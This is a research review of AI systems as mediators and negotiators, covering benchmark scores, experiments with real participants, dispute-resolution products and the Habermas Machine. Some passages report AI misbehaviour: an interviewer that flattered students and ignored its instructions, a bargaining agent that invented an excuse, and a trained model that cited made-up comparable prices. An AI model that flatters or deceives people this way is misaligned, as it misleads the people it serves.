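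The main measure is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes. If the parties reach 0.4 on a consensus scale from 0 to 1 without help, and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed a third of the gap. That is roughly what the best of the eight models achieved:

| Mediator | Average over all conditions | Basic condition only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 48.4% |
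| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 21.0% | 44.4% |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 20.4% | 35.4% |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 19.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.7% | 40.3% |

The basic condition uses the cases as first written, and its scores are medians of three runs. Qwen3-235B was clearly the best mediator in this condition, but it came fourth overall because it coped worst when the parties changed their approach. When the parties were competitive, the models' scores fell by 19 to 64 points. Qwen3-235B's score fell the most and dropped below zero, which means the parties ended up further apart than they would have been without it. The basic results alone are therefore a poor guide to choosing a mediator for a bitter dispute.

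Accommodating parties also reduced every model's score, by 14 to 67 points. Yun and colleagues count only what the mediator adds, and when one side concedes everything, a mediator may have little left to improve and may even hinder their progress. In the study by Liu and colleagues, accommodating parties made the most progress, but they made nearly all of it without a mediator.

The eight models also did better in commercial transactions, where they closed an average of 41% of the gap, than in disputes within an organization, where they closed 17%. Most earlier tests of AI in negotiation used transactions, so they probably overstated the systems' abilities. Speaking more often did not improve results. Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B spoke after almost a third of the parties' turns, more than any of the other models, and had the two lowest overall scores.

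"A third of the gap" is also a harsh summary in some ways. In every case, the parties had repeatedly failed to settle, whereas many real disputes need only a little help. The two commercial models were small and cheap, and GPT-5.4 wrote the cases but did not mediate them.

### Agreement is the wrong thing to count

Both benchmarks measure how much the parties agree. If the tenant and the landlord accept the even split, it gets the full score for consensus, just as the much better trade would. A mediator could score well by wearing people down until they split everything, without reading anybody's priorities. In *Mind or Message?*, 96.2% of the negotiations ended in agreement, but hardly any of the agreements were efficient.

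Yun and colleagues could have measured joint value. They used a table of points to instruct each party, and they could have used the same tables to score the final deal. They acknowledge that consensus leaves out satisfaction, fairness and trust, which they consider harder to score reliably, but joint value would have been easier to score than these.

Scoring mediators by agreement can also penalize good work. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well each intervention addressed the problems in the conversation, and the ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement then improved. Agreement often fell right after a highly rated intervention. Sometimes the parties rejected a sensible suggestion. In other cases, the mediator had brought a hidden disagreement into the open, which Liu and colleagues call "constructive friction". For example, a mediator who gets the tenant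 to mention the letters about damp will make the conversation worse for a while, so a score based on the next five turns will penalize the intervention.

The ratings may be biased toward GPT-4.1's own style. In the one case where the researchers compared models, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 to mediators running on GPT-4.1, 3.8 to those running on Claude Sonnet 4, and 3.9 to those running on o4-mini. Yet o4-mini produced the largest increase in agreement.

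*ProMediConv* (September 2026), a benchmark for legal disputes, likewise treats final outcomes as insufficient and examines how the mediator's moves change the parties' state of mind during the session. This is an improvement if someone also checks whether the mediator's beliefs about each party are correct. Neither of the benchmarks above has the mediator write down those beliefs, although comparing them with the parties' points would take only one extra question at the end of each session.

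### Parties with nothing else to find

A simulated party has only the interests that somebody wrote for it. This makes exact scoring possible, but it also removes much of what makes mediation difficult. The party can't be mistaken about how many points each topic is worth to it, and those points don't change when a question makes it think. A simulated tenant won't realize halfway through that the landlord's silence bothers them more than the money, as a real tenant might. In the cases by Yun and colleagues, each party's stances and points cover only the topics on a list that the mediator also has. A party can't have a private grievance about damp unless the writer made damp a topic, and then the mediator already knows to ask about it.

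Simulated parties may also be too easy to read. Hua and colleagues found that before training, their small model revealed its price limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages when it played the buyer in one marketplace game. Training it to get better results almost eliminated these disclosures. In a similar game, the trained model also learned to cite made-up comparable prices. A mediator that reads untrained agents well may therefore do much worse with an agent trained to bargain, or with a landlord who has negotiated before.

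Telling a model to be discreet doesn't fully solve the problem. People hide particular things for particular reasons, such as shame about money or fear of looking desperate, but a model told to hint at its priorities will hint at all of them in much the same way. Yun and colleagues had people judge whether the more volatile simulated parties came across as more volatile, but did not check whether the parties protected their interests as people do.

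Researchers could fix some of this within a simulation. They could give one party a reason that isn't on any list, tell it to mention the reason only if the mediator asks the right kind of question or earns some trust, and count how often each model finds it. They could also include parties with nothing to hide, to check whether the mediator reports a deeper interest anyway.

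## What has happened when AI mediators worked with real people?

Experiments with human participants could show whether an AI mediator can find an interest that nobody has listed, because real people, unlike simulated parties, have reasons that no researcher wrote for them. Few experiments have tested this. In most, the researchers either gave the AI system each person's priorities or assigned participants their priorities. Like the field studies of human mediators, these experiments usually measured whether people settled and whether they liked the mediator.

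### Messages that the parties never saw

In the early studies, the AI did not interact with real parties. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues invented 50 disputes of four messages each, about things like noisy dogs and undelivered orders. GPT-4o and human annotators each chose from 13 types of intervention, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information, and then wrote a message to the parties. Evaluators who didn't know who had written which message rated GPT-4o's as good as or better than the human's in 84% of the disputes.

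The human comparison was weak, because the annotators were the researchers themselves, and neither they nor the evaluators had any experience of mediation. One annotator wrote "B, you must delete the picture", which takes a side in a way that trained mediators avoid. Tan and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choice of intervention type was as good as or better than the humans' in 62% of disputes, but the humans' choice was as good as or better than GPT-4o's in 56%. The disputes involved no real parties, so nobody could check whether a message had identified what the people in a dispute wanted.

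*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, compared interventions by GPT-4 and by untrained people for recorded disputes. In the disputes, people had played the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey, a scenario that Hale and Gratch later used. Of the 106 people shown one intervention of each kind, 71 preferred GPT-4's.

Hale and colleagues then ran 98 live disputes with an untrained participant as mediator. The parties settled 81% of the time when the mediator spoke and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, which is not a significant difference. Afterwards, they asked GPT-4o where it would have stepped in, and split the disputes in half by how closely the human's timing had matched GPT-4o's. In the closer half, 11% ended without a deal, compared with 29% in the other half. The researchers see this as a sign that LLMs could mediate well.

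Some of this pattern could come from the measure of the match, which adds up the mismatch between the two mediators message by message. In a calm dispute where neither mediator would step in, the mismatch is zero, while in a long and angry dispute it has many chances to grow. Calm disputes are also more likely to settle, so the measure could predict settlement even if GPT-4o's timing were useless. A separate measure, of whether the human and GPT-4o had the same kind of reason for stepping in, doesn't have this flaw, and having the same kind of reason also predicted fewer failures. Still, no LLM spoke to the parties in either study.

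### A mediator with the priorities in front of it

Hale and Gratch put an AI mediator into live disputes. They recruited 164 people to play the seller of the jersey against an angry customer played by GPT-4o. Some had a mediator running on GPT-5, some had a human mediator recruited online, and the rest had none.

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
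| Ended without a deal | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The mediator could speak after every message from a party. The AI spoke only slightly more often than the human mediators but was far more likely to suggest a trade-off. For example, it might offer the parties a choice between a full refund if the customer returned the jersey and a partial refund with both reviews updated. A human mediator would typically write that "something else will have to be given up" without saying what. The AI also put more into each message, which probably partly explains why it suggested more trade-offs.

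All these suggestions had less effect than one might expect. The differences in how often the talks failed could easily be due to chance (p = .53). The AI's advantage over human mediators in joint value was larger in disputes with more room for trade, but this pattern just missed statistical significance (p = .056). Hale and Gratch don't report the same comparison with disputes that had no mediator. They counted a failed negotiation as zero points for both sides, and about half failed, so the AI's higher scores could reflect more deals rather than better ones.

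The two sides may not have had much to trade. The customer put 57 of 100 points on getting a refund, and sellers put an average of 39 on refusing one, so the refund was usually the top priority for both. On the researchers' scale of room for trade, a dispute with an average seller would score only about 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the dispute over the flat. Sellers varied a lot, but a dispute with more to trade would be a better test of a mediator that is good at suggesting trades.

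The AI seemed to calm people down. The share of negative emotion in sellers' messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI spoke to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly when a human mediator spoke, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions, and its ratings matched people's moderately well for anger but not at all for fear.

The AI and human mediators could both see the points showing each side's priorities. This made the comparison fair, but it meant the AI didn't have to work out those priorities itself, which is the harder part of the job. The human mediators also had no training, and a professional with the same list of points would probably have suggested more trades.

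### When the list goes out of date

The mediators' list may not have stayed accurate for long, since sellers' priorities before and after the dispute had a rank correlation of only .58. Suppose a seller starts with 45 points on refusing a refund and 25 on getting the customer's bad review taken down, and ends with the two reversed. The mediator proposes a full refund in exchange for taking down the review. The seller gets 25 points by the original list, so the mediator seems to have given away the seller's top priority, but 45 by the later list, which makes the suggestion a good one. The experiment scored deals by the points people entered beforehand, so a mediator who helped a seller see that the review mattered more would have got no credit for it.

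The study has no comparison group of people who filled in the form twice, 20 minutes apart, without a dispute in between. If their two answers also had a correlation of about .6, the form would be unreliable, and the mediators would have started with a poor list of people's priorities. If the correlation were .9, the dispute would have changed people's priorities. It would then be worth checking whether priorities changed more with an AI mediator, but Hale and Gratch report only one average for everyone.

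### Saying less

The AI in that experiment spoke about seven times per dispute, and one that spoke less might have done just as well. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had an LLM study transcripts of group conversations led by AI facilitators and write its own rules for leading them. A facilitator following these rules then worked with 154 new groups of three people. Each group discussed a policy, chose a charity and negotiated over real money, for a total of 462 conversations.

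Compared with facilitators that followed the researchers' own instructions, this one spoke about 25% less often and used 29% fewer words. People felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction, and the groups were about as productive. But the researchers compared groups that took part at different times, and every group had an AI facilitator, so the results don't show that having one is better than having none. The study also didn't test whether the facilitator could identify people's interests. In the negotiation, people divided a pot of money under rules that prevented an even split, and what each of them wanted was already known.

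### Interviewing people one at a time

Bergen and Kraus gave their AI interviewer no priorities, so their experiment comes closer to testing whether AI can find people's interests. Of the 38 students who prepared for the imaginary roommate dispute, 20 talked to the AI and 18 to a professional mediator.

All the modules in the AI system run on GPT-4o. After each message from a student, the prediction module rates the student from one to five on 11 scales and gives a short reason for each rating. These ratings guide the system's reply. The one-page report for the human mediator ranks the student's priorities, separates points that seem non-negotiable from those that seem flexible, and suggests compromises to explore.

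The AI's ratings were more accurate than the professionals' (an error of 0.61 against 0.95), but Bergen and Kraus never state exactly what they compared the ratings with. They most likely used the students' own survey answers, since the 11 scales closely match the survey's questions. Only three scales cover priorities (the importance of chores, guests and quiet hours). The rest cover things like frustration, trust in the mediator and confidence about negotiating. If the error is an average over all 11 scales, much of the AI's lead may come from predicting how much students trusted it.

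The students took the survey both before and after the conversation, and the paper doesn't specify which answers were used to check the predictions. If the later answers were used, the AI could have influenced what it was trying to predict. The AI and the professionals also interviewed different students, and one group may have been easier to predict.

None of the scales covers a student's reasons. The one-page reports may well include them, but nobody checked the reports against the students' actual reasons. Bergen and Kraus plan to have trained mediators evaluate the reports.

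One published exchange shows how the AI can miss an interest. A student wrote, "I don't want to dust or vacuum." The AI called this a reasonable preference and, without asking the reason for it, suggested pairing it with a chore the student was willing to do. A student with a dust allergy and one who is short of time would have got the same advice, although different chore schedules would suit them. The reply also went against the AI's instructions, which were to ask questions and not to offer solutions.

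### An interviewer that agrees too much

Students often commented that the AI was "too positive". About 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, nearly twice the professionals' rate. The issues also became slightly more important to students who talked to the AI, and less important to those who talked to a professional. Bergen and Kraus called this increase entrenchment and suspected that the AI's flattery was causing it.

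They revised the system and tested it on 22 more students. This time they instructed it to affirm less, challenge vague answers, ask how likely the student's hopes were to succeed, and ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" In the table below, changes are in points on a five-point scale, and an asterisk marks statistically significant changes in the students' confidence or trust.

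| | Original AI | Professional mediators | Revised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that affirmed the student | 36.6% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Change in importance of the issues | +0.20 | −0.36 | Not reported |
| Change in trust in the mediator | +0.67* | +0.64* | +0.41 |
| Change in confidence that everyone would do well | +0.80* | +0.73* | +0.41 |
| Change in confidence about negotiating | +0.34 | +0.91* | +0.73* |

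The revision stopped the flattery. Its purpose was to stop the issues from becoming more important to students, but Bergen and Kraus don't report whether it did, or how accurate the revised system's ratings were. Trust rose less than before, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. That could be chance, since the groups were small, or people may like a mediator more when it agrees with them.

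In the original system, the module that checks replies before they are sent rejected only 2.6% of them. The AI too often told students that their feelings made sense, but the module missed this because it checked replies one at a time, and there is nothing wrong with saying it once. A company that checks its mediator's messages individually could easily miss the same problem.

Entrenchment may not be the right word. The survey asked how important each issue was, and a person can care more about an issue while becoming more flexible about how to resolve it. A tenant who realizes during an interview that the move-out date matters because of the children may rate the date as more important but also be more willing to consider other places for them to sleep. Becoming less attached to an issue isn't always progress, since a mediator can talk people out of things they had good reason to want. The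 researchers could have distinguished these cases by asking students before and after which arrangements they would accept.

Lawyers describe a similar problem outside the laboratory. According to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, they complain that clients who consult AI develop unrealistic expectations of their cases, which makes settlement harder. The lawyers are not neutral witnesses, since they also complain that these clients second-guess them more often. But a client could plausibly leave a chatbot more certain than before, especially after telling it only their own side.

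### Couples with real quarrels

None of the disputes so far would have troubled the participants the next morning. Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakSoftly*, worked with 18 couples, first in simulated conflicts and then in real ones. Their chat app uses an LLM to catch verbal aggression and suggest a gentler wording. On request, it also helps each partner work out what both of them are feeling and what they need. (The approach behind it, Nonviolent Communication, uses "need" for almost anything that underlies a feeling, so many of these would be better described as interests.)

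In the simulated conflicts, the version with the most empathetic guidance worked best, changing both how people behaved and how they thought about the conflict. In real conflicts, a plainer version worked better because it took less mental effort. This is a good reason to be careful about role-play results, since a long, thoughtful question may help someone pretending to be angry more than someone who is actually angry. Chan and colleagues also warn that partners who see a chatbot as a referee may start competing over who is right.

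The app asks people about their reasons, but the study's main results are about how the conversations went, not whether the app described each partner accurately. *ASIDE* (2026) comes closer to testing that. In an exploratory study, 10 couples revisited a real text argument from more than a week earlier. Each partner separately edited an AI's guesses about what had been going on in their mind, and then they looked at both versions together. They had probably calmed down since the argument, and they could reject a guess outright. A larger study could count how many guesses people kept.

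### An AI on each side

Some experiments give each party its own AI system instead of a shared mediator. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played trading games in groups of three. The researchers assigned each player a private value for every color of chip, and players earned money by swapping chips they valued less for chips they valued more. Everyone played one game with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plans, and one with a delegate that made moves itself. Players could ignore the AI on any turn.

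| Type of help | Change in the group's share of possible gains | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 percentage points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19% |

The changes are relative to earlier groups without AI, which achieved about 54% of the possible gains. Only the delegate's effect was significant (p = .033), and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for three comparisons (p = .10). The remaining 21% of players would have chosen no AI.

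All three kinds of help used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhu and colleagues think the adviser achieved so little because people changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious trades that looked fair, such as swapping chips one for one. Time pressure may also have contributed, because players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took more than ten of them to respond, which left less time to read its advice.

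A mediator could face the same resistance. If the tenant and the landlord both think splitting everything evenly is the decent thing, they may turn down a trade that gives each of them more. Rejecting a better trade was a mistake in the chip game, where only the assigned values counted, but a real tenant may have a reason the mediator has missed. So a mediator should treat a refusal as a cue to ask another question, and the delegate's results are a poor argument for letting an AI settle a dispute without asking.

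In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude had to find out what people wanted before bargaining for them. It interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude agents then traded with each other for the employees, who couldn't intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

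One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic notes that, in a way, the agent had modeled his preferences uncannily well. The purchase matched his tastes but didn't account for why he would want to buy a snowboard. If the interviewer had asked what he hoped to do with his purchases, he might have mentioned that he already had one. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), which studies how people convey their preferences to AI agents, points out that an agent with no aims of its own can still fail a person who can't fully articulate what they want.

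Another agent, discussing a day out with an employee's dog, made up an excuse for its slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. This did no harm in that chat, but a mediator would take a detail like a recent move for an interest.

The researchers also ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of these runs, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for about $2.70 more than Haiku did and bought it for about $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who were represented by Opus in one run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

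These volunteers worked for the company that makes Claude, so they may have been unusually easy to please. But if people can't tell that their agent got them a worse price for a bicycle, they will probably struggle to notice that a mediator has misread their interests.

### Courts and dispute services

Software has been settling real disputes for years without looking for the parties' underlying interests. *Robot Mediator Settles Court Case for the First Time* (Bailey, 2019) describes a three-month dispute over unpaid counseling fees that the parties resolved with a program called Smartsettle ONE. They entered offers privately and didn't have to explain why they wanted the money. An algorithm moved them towards a figure both could accept and rewarded whoever approached it quickly.

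Courts are still cautious about going further. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, a program moves hundreds of credit card debt cases a year out of court and into conciliation. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Scaling Court Diversion*, generative AI helps by checking whether the paperwork meets the requirements, which isn't mediation. In April, the Los Angeles court announced a partnership with Stanford Law School and the company ODR.com to develop and test online dispute resolution for debt and family cases (Stanford Law School, 2026).

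The start-up Dyspute.ai offers Adri, an AI mediator meant for two-party disputes over less than $25,000. It costs $299 per case, according to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026). Adri interviews each party privately by chat and writes a summary, which the party can revise before the other side sees it. Adri then proposes a settlement. Each party votes on the proposal and can tell Adri in confidence why it voted no. Adri can make up to 15 proposals over seven days.

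The company's founder, Renee Jackson, told Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* that the interviews are meant to draw out each party's underlying interests and goals. Letting people correct a summary is a good way to do this, but the other side will also read Adri's summary. A tenant checking it for errors is also deciding what the landlord should know, and may delete the sentence that would have helped. Adri could avoid this by writing two summaries and keeping one private.

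Adri can also rewrite a party's angry messages before they go to the other side. LawNext quotes Jackson as saying it keeps the factual point and takes out the emotion. That may well prevent some fights. But if a tenant is furious about three unanswered letters, the fury shows how much those letters matter to the tenant, and a calm sentence about damp may not convey that.

No published results yet show how well Adri works. In an exercise with Jackson's negotiation students, seven groups used a human mediator and seven used an AI, and many students preferred the AI. The original version ran without human involvement, but testers often wanted a person in the process, so Dyspute.ai now sells mainly to mediation providers who can step in. Mediation Magazine reports that trials with these providers were just starting to produce data from real cases, and that Jackson hoped to have a meaningful amount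 by the fall.

That data could reveal more about interests than any of the experiments above, because Adri records what each party said at the start and why it later rejected a proposal. If a tenant rejects an offer for a reason that isn't in the interview or the summary, the interview probably missed something. A provider with a few hundred cases could count how often this happens and read those interviews to see which question would have brought out the reason.

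## When AI drafts the agreement, whose interests does it express?

Adri drafts a settlement and asks each party to vote on it. Even if both vote yes, the draft may not express what they want. The best evidence on this comes from the Habermas Machine, a system for finding common ground on political questions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK, who ranked and criticized what it wrote, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

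### How the machine writes a statement

Most participants worked in groups of five and discussed questions such as whether to privatize the National Health Service. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, of 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
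4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to get several statements to show the group.
5. The members rank these statements and privately criticize the winner. The system uses the critiques to write new ones, which the members rank too.

The system combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement wins if it beats each of the others by majority. If none does because the group's preferences run in a circle, the method compares chains of pairwise wins. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16.

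The model in the third step is a very limited party model. It learned from earlier participants' rankings to predict which text a person will prefer, without having to identify the reasons. According to the later essay by Tessler and colleagues, this simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement than any other part of the system.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and had one member of each group act as mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

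The human mediators were trained amateurs, and this experiment left out the critiques, so it shows only that the machine writes a somewhat more popular first draft than they do. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

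Groups also became less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions, without a group statement, did not move closer together. But groups converged similarly in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from having somebody write a common text rather than from the AI itself.

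The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and groups again moved closer together. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that bias in the machine's statements caused these shifts.

The researchers also checked whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions. They converted every opinion and statement into numbers and measured where each fell on a line between "yes" and "no". In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The critiques therefore gave the minority more influence over the text than its size alone would have. Participants' own opinions tended to move towards the majority's.

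This is reassuring about positions but shows little about interests. The line between "yes" and "no" measures which side a text takes, but it leaves out most of a person's reasons. A revised statement could move towards the minority's position without mentioning any of their reasons.

### What an endorsement shows

Suppose a group is discussing whether the council should close the high street to cars. One resident writes, "I'm against this. People need to be able to drive into town." The machine drafts:

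> We support closing the high street to cars at weekends, as long as shops can still receive deliveries.

The resident ranks this first, because the other drafts close the street all week. The machine has found a compromise between the positions, and nothing in the ranking suggests that it has missed anything. Then the resident writes a critique:

> Weekends are better than all week, but the only chemist open on Sundays is on that street, and I can't walk there from the car park.

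The first ranking showed only that the draft was the best of those on offer, but the critique expresses an interest that other outcomes would also serve. With a drop-off bay outside the chemist, the resident might even accept closing the street all week, which would have looked like a defeat for their side.

Some evidence suggests that critiques add information of this kind. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. People ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

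The critiques must have contained something people wanted in the text, but not necessarily their reasons for wanting it. A critique such as "This is too soft on drivers" only restates a position. The researchers have published their data, so somebody could count how many critiques gave a reason missing from the original opinion.

After 60% of rounds, participants said in a survey that their view had not changed. Yet after two-thirds of rounds, they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. The machine may have put into words what people had struggled to say in five minutes, or people may have adopted a fluent paragraph that was close enough to their view. A mediator could find out which by asking people a few days later to explain their view without the statement in front of them.

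### Trusting the author

People may endorse a statement partly because of who they think wrote it. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. In a letter to *Science*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised concerns about how objective the machine seemed to participants. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people's trust may have come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method. In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra adds that people may examine a statement less critically if they think it is neutral.

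The label could also have the opposite effect. In a study of 1,850 Germans, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (*Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, 2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI and expected it to be of lower quality. Those who join anyway may be unusually trusting. Researchers could settle much of this by telling one group that an AI wrote a statement and another that a person wrote it, much as Ross and Stillinger varied the attributed source of the arms-reduction proposal.

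In their essay, Tessler and colleagues suggest explaining clearly how the system works, showing people the rankings it has predicted for them, and letting them correct any mistakes. This would clear up some misunderstandings and give the system better information, but it wouldn't reveal how much of an endorsement is due to the label.

### Equal votes and unequal stakes

The Habermas Machine counts everyone's ranking equally, which seems fair when the question is the voting age. It seems less fair if four people would quite like a quieter high street and the fifth would lose access to a chemist. Rankings prevent anyone from gaining influence by exaggerating how much they care, but they also hide that one person really has more to lose.

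According to the essay, designers can change the voting rule to give minorities more influence. An earlier version of the system could choose the statement that the group's most dissatisfied member would like best. But the person with the most at stake isn't always in the minority or the most dissatisfied. Rankings alone don't show who that person is, so the system has to assess how the draft would affect each person.

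### Agreement as the goal

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to treating agreement as the goal and argues that the design takes people's preferences as given, keeps participants from arguing with each other, and cannot finish without an agreed text. Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name again.

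The complaint that the system treats preferences as fixed is only partly right. People wrote their critiques after reading a statement that drew on everyone's opinions, and many changed their positions, but they never had to answer another person's argument. The complaint that the system always produces a text matters more for mediation, where failing to agree is sometimes the right result. A drafting system should be able to report that it can't find a text both sides would accept.

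Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they don't fully share its view, and called this a form of "settled disagreement". That is a reasonable defense of the machine as a democratic tool, but it makes endorsement weaker evidence of what people want. The resident might endorse the weekend closure out of respect for the process, even though they still couldn't get to the chemist on Sunday.

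### When an agent writes the opinion too

In the Habermas Machine, people at least write their own opinions. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can later join a discussion and write an opinion without asking the user again. Agents also propose and rank joint statements, and users can correct anything written in their name.

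Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they first interviewed the user about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 with notes and 0.649 after interviews, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Agents from outside the website probably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as alike.

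Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people who sit through such an interview may have more distinctive views. Still, the most likely explanation is that the agents filled gaps in their notes with what language models usually write about the subject. A statement based on such opinions could win wide support among the agents while expressing the interests of very few users. A tenant represented by an agent would be safer insisting on a new interview before each dispute.

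### Agreement in simulated disputes

In private disputes, unlike political discussions, the parties have to live with the terms. To study these disputes, Chen, Li and colleagues built AgentMediation, described in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025). LLMs play the parties and the mediator in simulations based on 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The parties state their claims, and the mediator receives the facts and drafts a solution. The parties then bargain over the draft for up to five rounds before the mediator writes the final version.

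The researchers ran more than 14,000 simulations, some with instructions about how the parties should behave. The table below shows the parties' ratings of their own satisfaction and an LLM's ratings of the consensus, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How all the parties behaved | Everyone accepted | Consensus | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborating | 99% | 76.3 | 61.1 |
| Compromising | 99% | 75.3 | 58.7 |
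| Accommodating | 97% | 75.5 | 53.4 |
| No instructions | 82% | 71.0 | 54.8 |
| Avoiding conflict | 37% | 60.8 | 44.7 |
| Competing | 11% | 33.0 | 35.0 |

Accommodating parties accepted nearly every settlement but were only moderately satisfied. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. The gap between acceptance and satisfaction is not good evidence for this by itself, since it is also 15 to 17 points in most of the other rows. Comparing accommodating parties with collaborating ones is more revealing. The two groups had almost the same acceptance and consensus scores, but accommodating parties were about eight points less satisfied.

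That result comes partly from the study's design, because the researchers told accommodating parties to put other people's interests first. But a mediator who looked only at the first two columns would still have missed it.

The study also included a small test of the drafting, in which legal experts compared 20 simulated mediations with versions that other experts had reconstructed from the same case descriptions. They preferred the AI's preliminary solution in half the cases and the human one in a tenth. They nearly always rated the two final solutions as equally feasible, lawful and good at covering the parties' claims. But claims are positions, and a settlement can address all of them without addressing any of the parties' reasons for making them.

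Real parties would probably agree less often than these did. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave LLM agents the initial answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. The agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. Solving a puzzle is different from settling a dispute, but the result is a good reason to be skeptical of acceptance rates of 97% or 99%.

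### A clause that both sides rank first

With only two parties, the Habermas Machine's voting rule ranks one draft above another only if both parties prefer it. If they disagree, the drafts tie. In the dispute over the flat, the rule would correctly rank the trade worth 150 points above the even split, because both sides do better. But a draft that was better for the tenant would tie with one that was better for the landlord.

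A draft that both parties rank first wins outright, and an easy way to write one is to be vague. Suppose the deposit is $2,000 and the system has three drafts of the clause on repairs:

| The landlord may keep | Tenant expects the landlord to keep | Landlord expects to keep |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | $400 |
| $800 | $800 | $800 |
| The reasonable cost of repairs | $200 | $1,000 |

The tenant and the landlord both rank the last draft first, the tenant because they think the repairs are minor and the landlord because they plan to repaint the whole flat. But the tenant expects to get $1,800 back and the landlord expects to keep $1,000, which adds up to $800 more than the deposit. They will discover the discrepancy when the landlord sends the bill. A system that searches for whatever both sides will endorse can produce this result without anyone intending it.

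Researchers who work on joint statements have noticed the same tendency. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, points out that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones. Selecting statements by agreement alone may therefore produce common ground too vague to support a peace agreement. In their essay, Tessler and colleagues similarly suggest that aiming for endorsement in large groups might lead to short statements with little substance.

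Low and colleagues tested ten ways of producing a joint statement on ten discussions from their website. Two LLMs judged how well each statement represented the participants' views and whether a policymaker could act on it. No method was best at both. The sample was small and the participants themselves were not the judges, but the result fits the deposit example.

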